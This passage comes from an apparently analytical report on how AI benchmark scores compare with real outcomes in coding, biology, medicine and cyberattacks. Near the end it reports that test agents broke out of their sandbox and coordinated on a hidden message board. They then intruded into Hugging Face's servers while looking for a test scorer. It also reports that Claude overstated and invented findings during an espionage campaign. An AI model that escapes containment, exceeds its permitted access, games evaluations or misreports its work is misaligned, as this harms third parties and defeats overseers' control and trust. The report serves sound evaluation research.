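METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because they had no chance to respond to comments and try again, as human contributors usually do when a patch is rejected. METR thinks better prompting would probably have fixed many of the problems with style and project standards. The patches also came from runs with an older scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that an upgrade in February 2026 significantly improved models' scores, though METR guesses a better scaffold would raise test scores and merge rates about equally.

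### Tests that rejected correct work

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or faults in the benchmark. It selected the 138 problems (27.6% of the total) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers then reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

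The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, the model has to make a tool that draws diagrams of code take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it had given its function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original human patch fixed three bugs, and the tests check for all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the bug that was described but not the other two.

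These faults make scores too low. METR's maintainers reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected patch on only 1 of 27 problems. Both results can be true, because OpenAI examined whether a test could reject a correct patch, on problems chosen because a model kept failing them, while METR examined whether particular failed patches were good enough to merge, and many would have had other defects. METR's sample was also small and not random. With 1 case in 27, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

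### Answers the models had seen

The second reason OpenAI gave was contamination, which makes scores too high. The problems, the discussions about them and the human fixes are all public, and AI developers train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of these problems required a parameter named `edit_only` without clearly asking for it. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

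To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. Each model could reproduce the human fix, or details of the problem's wording, for some problems. Gemini did this from the problem's identification number alone, including the line numbers of the change.

Memorisation helps most on the problems with unfair tests. A model that can't guess the name `get_annotation` from the bug report may remember it from the published fix. Memorisation can then offset the unfair test, so that a model capable of fixing the bug passes, as it should, but only because it had seen the answer.

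Later scores suggest that this happened often, or that the audit was too severe. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, according to Anthropic, so it must have solved at least 51 of the 82. Anthropic screened its models' patches for signs of memorisation, such as comments copied word for word from the human fix, and rescored the models without the flagged problems. With the screening at its standard setting, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the improvement from one model to the next. The screening is less useful for measuring how much memorisation raised each model's score, because it can't detect a model that remembers an answer and rewrites it in its own words.

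### Tests that accepted wrong work

Some SWE-bench tests are too weak to catch faulty patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write extra tests. These targeted code that the original tests never ran and deliberately faulty patches that the original tests had passed. The extra tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on the public leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth. In one problem, a program has to hand a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so it passed 25 patches that would fail if the password were a number.

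The stronger tests are sometimes wrong too. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) describes a recheck of 90 of these patches, all for Django. Of the 60 that the new tests had rejected, 8 were correct, and of the 30 that they had accepted, 3 were wrong. If the same share of all the rejected patches were correct as in the sample of 60, about 17% of the passing patches would still be wrong, not counting wrong patches that the new tests accepted.

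It is sometimes hard to tell whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses an audit called PatchDiff, in which the auditors compared 877 passing patches with the human fixes and found that 260 seemed to behave differently. They examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51.

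### Whether the errors cancel out

The share of problems a model really solved is its score, minus the wrong patches that passed, plus the correct patches that failed. The published figures aren't good enough to calculate this. Yu and colleagues' tests lowered the 30 agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points. If a model had correctly fixed all 82 problems that OpenAI found faulty and got no credit for any of them, its score would be 16.4 points too low. That is an extreme case, and the true figure is probably much smaller, but the two figures are close enough that we can't be sure whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

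A proper calculation would require a list of the faulty problems and each model's results on them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdicts on individual problems. Wu and colleagues warn against extending the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected problems that a model often failed. Brand and Denain had earlier checked 40 problems by hand and estimated that only 5 to 10% of the 500 were faulty, but the 82 faulty problems OpenAI found already make up 16.4%.

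The effect of contamination is even harder to estimate. Estimating it would require testing the same models on equally difficult problems they could not have seen, and two sets of problems are never exactly equal in difficulty. So nobody can compute the net error in measuring a model's ability to fix unfamiliar bugs.

If the benchmark is instead meant to measure the share of these particular problems on which a maintainer would accept the patch, METR's 24 points is a direct estimate of the net error, a clear overstatement. It covers both weak tests and poor code quality, and METR got a similar result when it corrected for wrongly rejected patches. But it doesn't account for contamination. Maintainers would presumably merge a patch that a model had memorised from the project's history, so even the adjusted merge rate may be too high for new bugs.

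In February OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with SWE-Bench Pro, a set of larger problems on which it had found less contamination. The best score on the 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of these problems and estimates that about 30% are broken. Most of the faults again penalised correct work. In one problem, the instructions specify a single space at the start of a line, but the tests require two. The engineers who reviewed the problems also found that 9.4% had weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July.

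### Timing developers with and without AI

In early 2025, before its maintainer study, METR ran a randomised trial that directly tested whether AI saves programmers time. Maintainers' verdicts on finished patches can't settle that question, because a patch that needs an hour of repairs may still be quicker than starting from nothing, while a bad patch may take longer to read than it would take to write a good one.

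Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI on each task. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers paid the developers $150 an hour. When allowed AI, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

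The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. METR has since noted that the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, which was part of the reason the result surprised people.

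Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code extremely well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The assistants lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the projects. The assistants were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. Finally, overconfidence led developers to use AI where it did not help. Most of these factors would not apply to someone starting a new project or working in unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues did not extend their result to such cases.

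The 19% figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages show a 34% slowdown, which the researchers adjusted down because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. The trial may still have overstated the slowdown. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant said they had avoided submitting important or daunting tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. If others did the same, the trial missed some of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

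### The follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results, in which a negative number means that AI saved time:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
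| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so these figures alone do not show that AI saved any time in the second trial. But METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than measured, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

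Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three, so all ten take 14.4 hours instead of 20, a saving of 28%. If the developer withholds the three tasks on which AI helps most, a trial of the other seven would find a saving of only 10%.

METR made the problem worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by turning the study down. Some participants ran an AI agent on one task while working on another and found it hard to say how long each had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

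*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a time saving of 6% across the whole sample and between 5% and 25% in different circumstances. A calculation that deliberately favoured large savings, to see how much selection might have hidden, gave 20%. These estimates suggest a real but moderate saving, though no reanalysis can recover tasks that developers never submitted. METR has concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial is no longer reliable.

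People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. AI may have become much more useful since early 2025, but the developers in the first trial had also been sure that it was helping them.

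### Pass rates and usable work

Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, believing it can handle 70% of the team's bugs. That reading was wrong for the models in METR's maintainer study. If the study's average ratio between merge rates and test scores applied to this model, maintainers would accept its patches for about 41% of the benchmark's problems, even after adjusting for noisy reviews. The team would also have to read every patch to identify the acceptable ones.

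Neither METR's maintainer study nor its trials established the upper limit of what the models could do. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that, on some of the same projects, autonomous agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a fix right but neglected documentation, tests or formatting. A second attempt could plausibly correct many of these omissions. To find out, researchers would have to return the rejected patches to the models with the maintainers' comments, count how many became acceptable, and measure how much of the maintainers' time that took.

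## Biology and medical tests against trials of people using the models

METR's trials timed programmers with years of experience. Researchers in biology and medicine have studied people with much less training, such as a novice in a laboratory or someone at home with a headache. They asked how much a model helps these people if it does as well as an expert on a written test.

### What "cannot rule out" means

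In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Until about then, METR explains, developers could use biology tests to help rule out danger, because a model that knew less than the experts could hardly replace one. Developers could no longer make this argument once models outscored the experts, but the scores did not prove that a novice with o3 could work like a virologist.

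In response, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models would give a novice substantial help toward a biological weapon, though neither claimed to have shown that its model could take a novice all the way to one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own trials had found notable uplift for novices on tasks about acquiring such weapons, but that earlier trials of this kind were very small, with perhaps 8 to 10 participants.

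A developer that says it "cannot rule out" large uplift may still think it unlikely. If the developer puts the chance at 10%, a good trial that finds little uplift does not make the warning an error. It would be an error if the developer already had evidence that settled the matter, or if developers issued many such warnings and large uplift followed much less often than they had thought likely. Even at 10%, adding safeguards can be the right decision if the harm would be bad enough.

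### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial so far of whether models help novices in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked in the laboratory from June to August 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result.

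Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions or teacher. Together, the tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P |
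|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, models had no detectable effect on completing the core tasks, though cell culture came closest to showing one. P is below 0.05 for regular attenders, but this is one of several comparisons, and it excludes people who dropped out, who may have differed between the groups.

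Other results also suggest that the models helped a little. Participants with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than those without. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped most with getting started.

Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five of the trial's tasks. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance. It still suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely for novices like these using the models of mid-2025.

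### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. If one more person in the model group had finished and one fewer in the internet group, the model group would have had the higher completion rate. The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

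The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, a difference that a trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting. But only 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise completion to about 12%, or nearly 60 more people in a thousand similar people. Even a tripling of the odds had about a one in four chance of going undetected.

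The trial also had no group tutored by a human expert. Eight weeks may be too short for most novices to complete the tasks, however good the advice. If so, the result would reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than the abilities of the models.

### What forecasters expected

Unlike the developers, forecasters had committed themselves to numbers. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

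| Group | Internet only | With models | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The overall forecast for the model group was about five times too high, a log ratio of +1.65 (ln(27/5.2)). Of this error, +0.60 (ln(12/6.6)) came from underestimating how hard the tasks would be for people without models. The remaining +1.05 came from expecting models to more than double the success rate.

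That second part is much less certain, because it depends on an observed ratio based on nine people. In their pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues estimate the effect on core completion as a ratio of about 1.32. If that is right, the forecasters' error about the benefit of models shrinks to about +0.53, roughly the same size as their error about the laboratory work. The virologists' forecasts, for example, were the furthest off, but the ratio between their two medians was almost exactly the pooled estimate, so they seem to have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

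When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% in 2030. The forecasters may have overcorrected. The trial's 5.2% completion rate was imprecise, since one more or one fewer participant completing the tasks would have changed it by 1.3 points.

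### Novices on computer-based tasks

Models helped novices far more when the whole task was on a computer. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI (which supplies data and tests to AI developers) and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave novices problems from eight sets of biology-related tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several leading models and others only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of the scores.

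On the virology test that o3 had done so well on, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

Despite this help, the novices often did worse than the models did alone:

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
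|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% |

On the first two tests, a novice who pasted in each question and copied the answer would probably have scored much higher than the participants did. Most participants did not trust the models enough to do that. About 83% tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models gave different answers. A novice who can't judge the answers will sometimes reject a correct one, and the participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

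Humanity's Last Exam is the exception. On this exam, novices could consult several models and a tool that searches the web and writes research reports, while the models alone got a single attempt at each question. But a few participants also found the exam's questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Some of the novices' advantage may therefore have come from finding the questions online.

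The short-question results come from only ten people, who each answered many questions over two months. The other 47 participants did the programming and multi-step tasks, usually one each. On one of the multi-step sets, the internet group scored slightly higher, 58.2% against 53.4%, but the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for the models to add.

The large uplift here is consistent with the small effect in Active Site's laboratory trial. A model's answer can be all that a question-answering task requires, but in a laboratory someone still has to understand the answer and carry it out by hand. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, the people with models became less convinced that models were helping, while the people without them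 became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Wrong advice in the laboratory transcripts

Participants' difficulties went beyond poor manual skill. In November 2026 SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a reanalysis of the conversations between participants and models in the Active Site trial. It closely examines a step in the DNA task that requires no manual skill, in which participants chose which of the supplied materials to combine and how.

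The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen the right materials because their requests included them. Only 12 of the 56 finished the task, a success rate of 21%, which suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong materials, and their notebooks show that they used them. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a method that could have worked. Counting only those 29 gives a success rate of 41% for the manual part. This is probably too high for the whole group, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate "could be as high as" 41%.

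Models had often given participants the wrong advice at this step, so they lacked some of the ability that had seemed to be lost between model and user. The test on which o3 beat the virologists was a poor guide to performance at this step, even though the step is done entirely on a computer.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they handle poorly written prompts better. A new trial could therefore find more uplift. But better advice at one step doesn't show how many novices would finish, and no published trial seems to have repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models.

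### How a trial can understate what practised users get

A trial measures the model and its users together, so if participants use the model badly, the result will be lower than what practised users could get. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, but some participants hardly used them, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. A photograph can help a model work out what has gone wrong. METR adds that other people may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, and the trial will be over by then.

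More practice might not have changed much. Within the model group, neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success at cell culture. But those participants were all beginners, and they could have sent the model many questions without knowing what to ask.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. The 5.2% therefore probably overstates the share of novices who could complete such a project alone. However, the effect that Hong and colleagues measured may well understate how much a determined person with a year to practise could gain from the models, and the researchers warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

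Trials are also slow. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for good biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR notes that developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. It proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to judge how far to trust the quicker tests in between. This approach would not work for models with published weights.

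Amazon did run a large trial before release, using written plans instead of laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which people with a little scientific training planned simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

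By one measure, the model's instructions sometimes reached an expert's standard in all four areas. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only in the radiological area. Anyone who treated expert-level instructions as proof of uplift would have overestimated the model in the other three, at least for planning. Building a working weapon also takes much more than a good plan, so treating even the radiological result as evidence of practical ability would overstate what the same people could do.

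### Members of the public with medical chatbots

The gap between a model's score and its users' results was widest in medicine. In February 2026 Bean and colleagues published "Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions" in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever other method they liked. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly out of breath (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). Participants had to say what was probably wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital.

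The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. These are the shares of correct answers, combining figures from *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*:

| Question | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| What is the condition? | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| What should the person do? | Just over 56% | About 44% |

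The 94.9% figure overstates how often the public would identify the condition with a model's help by more than 60 points. For choosing the right course of action, the overstatement is about 12 points. This gap is smaller partly because the models themselves were not very good at choosing a course of action. People can also choose correctly without knowing the diagnosis, since there are only a few options.

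People using other methods, mostly search engines, identified the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than people using chatbots. The two groups made about equally good decisions about what to do. The chatbots had nearly perfect scores themselves but gave their users no advantage over a web search.

The conversations went wrong at several points. Users often didn't know which details mattered and gave only a few at a time. Models sometimes changed their advice because of small differences in wording. When one participant described a brain haemorrhage as "the worst headache ever" that had come on suddenly, GPT-4o correctly told them to get help at once. When another described a "terrible headache", GPT-4o said it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark room. The models also mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and users sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis.

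Moderate losses at a few successive steps are enough to produce a gap of this size. Suppose, using invented percentages, that users mention the crucial details in 70% of conversations, the model then names the right condition in 80% of those, and the user accepts it 60% of the time. If the user can't get the answer any other way, the final success rate is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 34%. Improving the model's medical knowledge might do little, since raising the 80% to 100% would bring the total only to 42%. More computation might not help much either. AISI found that HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual budget, and a model can't reliably infer a symptom that the user left out, however long it reasons.

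*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* uses the term "preformulation gap" for what the usual tests leave out. In a benchmark question, someone has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in order. A doctor seeing a real patient has to do much of that work by asking questions. A test that starts from the finished description can't measure whether a model would ask them.

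The tests clearly overstated what the models could do for ordinary users, but this result covers only models that were current in late 2024. The gap between test scores and users' results might be much smaller for a newer model that prompts users for missing symptoms before answering. The participants were also acting out a written case. People who are really ill might take more care over the conversation, but they would have to describe their symptoms without a doctor's summary, so it is hard to say whether the study made the gap too wide or too narrow.

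### Clinicians and medical students

Users with medical training can get much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed diseases of the joints and immune system. Students with a model got 77.5% of the diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model diagnosed it correctly, and none of the others did.

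The students probably knew which findings to give the model and could recognise a sensible answer. Most of them couldn't solve the cases unaided, so there was also a lot of room for their results to improve. The size of the uplift depends on both how good the model is and how badly people do without it.

Better diagnoses may still not make patients measurably healthier. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya to work with or without a language model built into the patient records. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the model group and 2.0% in the other group.

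After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers concluded that the model was safe and that any benefit was probably modest. As in Active Site's trial, the outcome was so rare that the trial could have missed a useful effect. Nearly 98% of patients had no treatment failure even without the model, so the model could have improved many decisions without changing the failure rate much.

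### The same model through a website

Some of the gap may come from differences in how testers and users reach a model. Testers usually use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text directly to the model. Most people use a chatbot's website or app, where the developer may add hidden instructions, tools and filters. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions through both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The questions came from nine benchmarks of general ability, factual reliability, social bias and flattery.

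All seven systems scored lower through the website than through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points and by 3.4 on average, so the API scores slightly overstate how well the systems do for someone who uses the website. Repeated attempts at a question also agreed less often through the website (94.8% of the time) than through the API (96.9%).

On individual benchmarks the difference sometimes went the other way. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.5% through the API and 93.9% through the website. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 92.8% through the API and 90.8% through the website, so which model did better depended on whether people used the API or the website. The largest gap was 28.4 points, on the test of flattery, where the website version of Claude Haiku 4.5 took the user's side in both versions of a dispute more often than the API version did.

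Wang and colleagues could not find the cause. Adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the website's but did not close the gap in accuracy. The companies may also run slightly different models on the API and the website, which an outsider can't check.

The average of 3.4 points that Wang and colleagues found is much smaller than the 60 points that Bean and colleagues found, although the two studies used different models and questions. Wang and colleagues tested the models without human users and sent each question complete and in a new conversation, so their figure excludes the problems that arose in the Oxford participants' conversations with chatbots. They also switched off tools such as web search where they could, so people who use chatbots with those tools on may get better answers than either set of scores suggests.

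## Two real intrusions against earlier evaluations of the models

Two intrusions into real computer systems give evidence about users more capable than the novices and patients in the biology and medical trials. In 2025 a state-sponsored group used Claude to attack companies and government agencies. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company during a test. Within about two weeks of each attack, the developer published an assessment that seems to contradict what happened.

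### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

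The attackers had built a scaffold that divided each attack into smaller tasks for several copies of Claude. The model mapped networks, found flaws, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. It mostly used ordinary open-source security tools. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

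Based on the speed and volume of requests and the pattern of activity, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The estimate does not measure how often that work succeeded. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything it reported. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

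Some outside experts doubted the account. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. Anthropic's report names no victims and omits the technical traces that other companies could use to look for the same group, so outsiders can't check the 80 to 90% figure. But Anthropic does not claim that the model worked reliably for the attackers, which weakens Tentler's objection.

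### Which model the attackers used

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model still failed the hardest hacking challenges. Feedback from red-teamers, experts who probe a model for dangerous abilities, suggested that the model was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". When Anthropic published its account of the campaign in November, some readers concluded that the campaign had proved the card wrong.

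Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, about two weeks after it detected the campaign, so the attackers had presumably been using an older model. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are the obvious candidates, but Anthropic has not named the version, so we can't tell which system card to compare with the campaign.

The intrusions still count indirectly against the Sonnet 4.5 card. The card reported better scores than earlier models in all areas, so if an older model could do most of the work in these intrusions, Sonnet 4.5 probably could too. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks, so this is not certain, but it is likely for work this varied.

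So whether the card was wrong depends on what "mostly autonomous" means. Claude did most of the work, but people made the important decisions and had built the scaffold. Anthropic itself called the campaign a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention", which is hard to reconcile with the card. The company may have known about the campaign when it finished the card, since it spent the ten days after detection working out the extent of the attack. If so, the red-teamers or the people who wrote the card may have used a stricter standard.

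The campaign is weaker evidence against the word "advanced", because the attackers relied on standard tools. Anthropic's scaling policy at the time focused on sophisticated destructive attacks, and its examples included chains of unknown flaws, complex malware and extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. The campaign resembles only the last of these, so a higher estimate of capability might not have changed the safeguards.

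The card therefore probably understated how much of an ordinary intrusion Sonnet 4.5 could carry out for a capable team. The size of the error is unknown because the card's statement summarized expert opinion and the campaign produced no comparable score.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model gets a known software flaw and must turn it into a working attack that retrieves a flag. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

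The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, an internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents (copies of a model running in a scaffold) used flaws in this service to reach the internet. They also used the service as a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Many agents were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

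OpenAI invited METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

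On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July.

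OpenAI at first thought the agents were looking for the test's answers, but METR found that they had already worked out how to calculate the flags. The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they searched Hugging Face mainly for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

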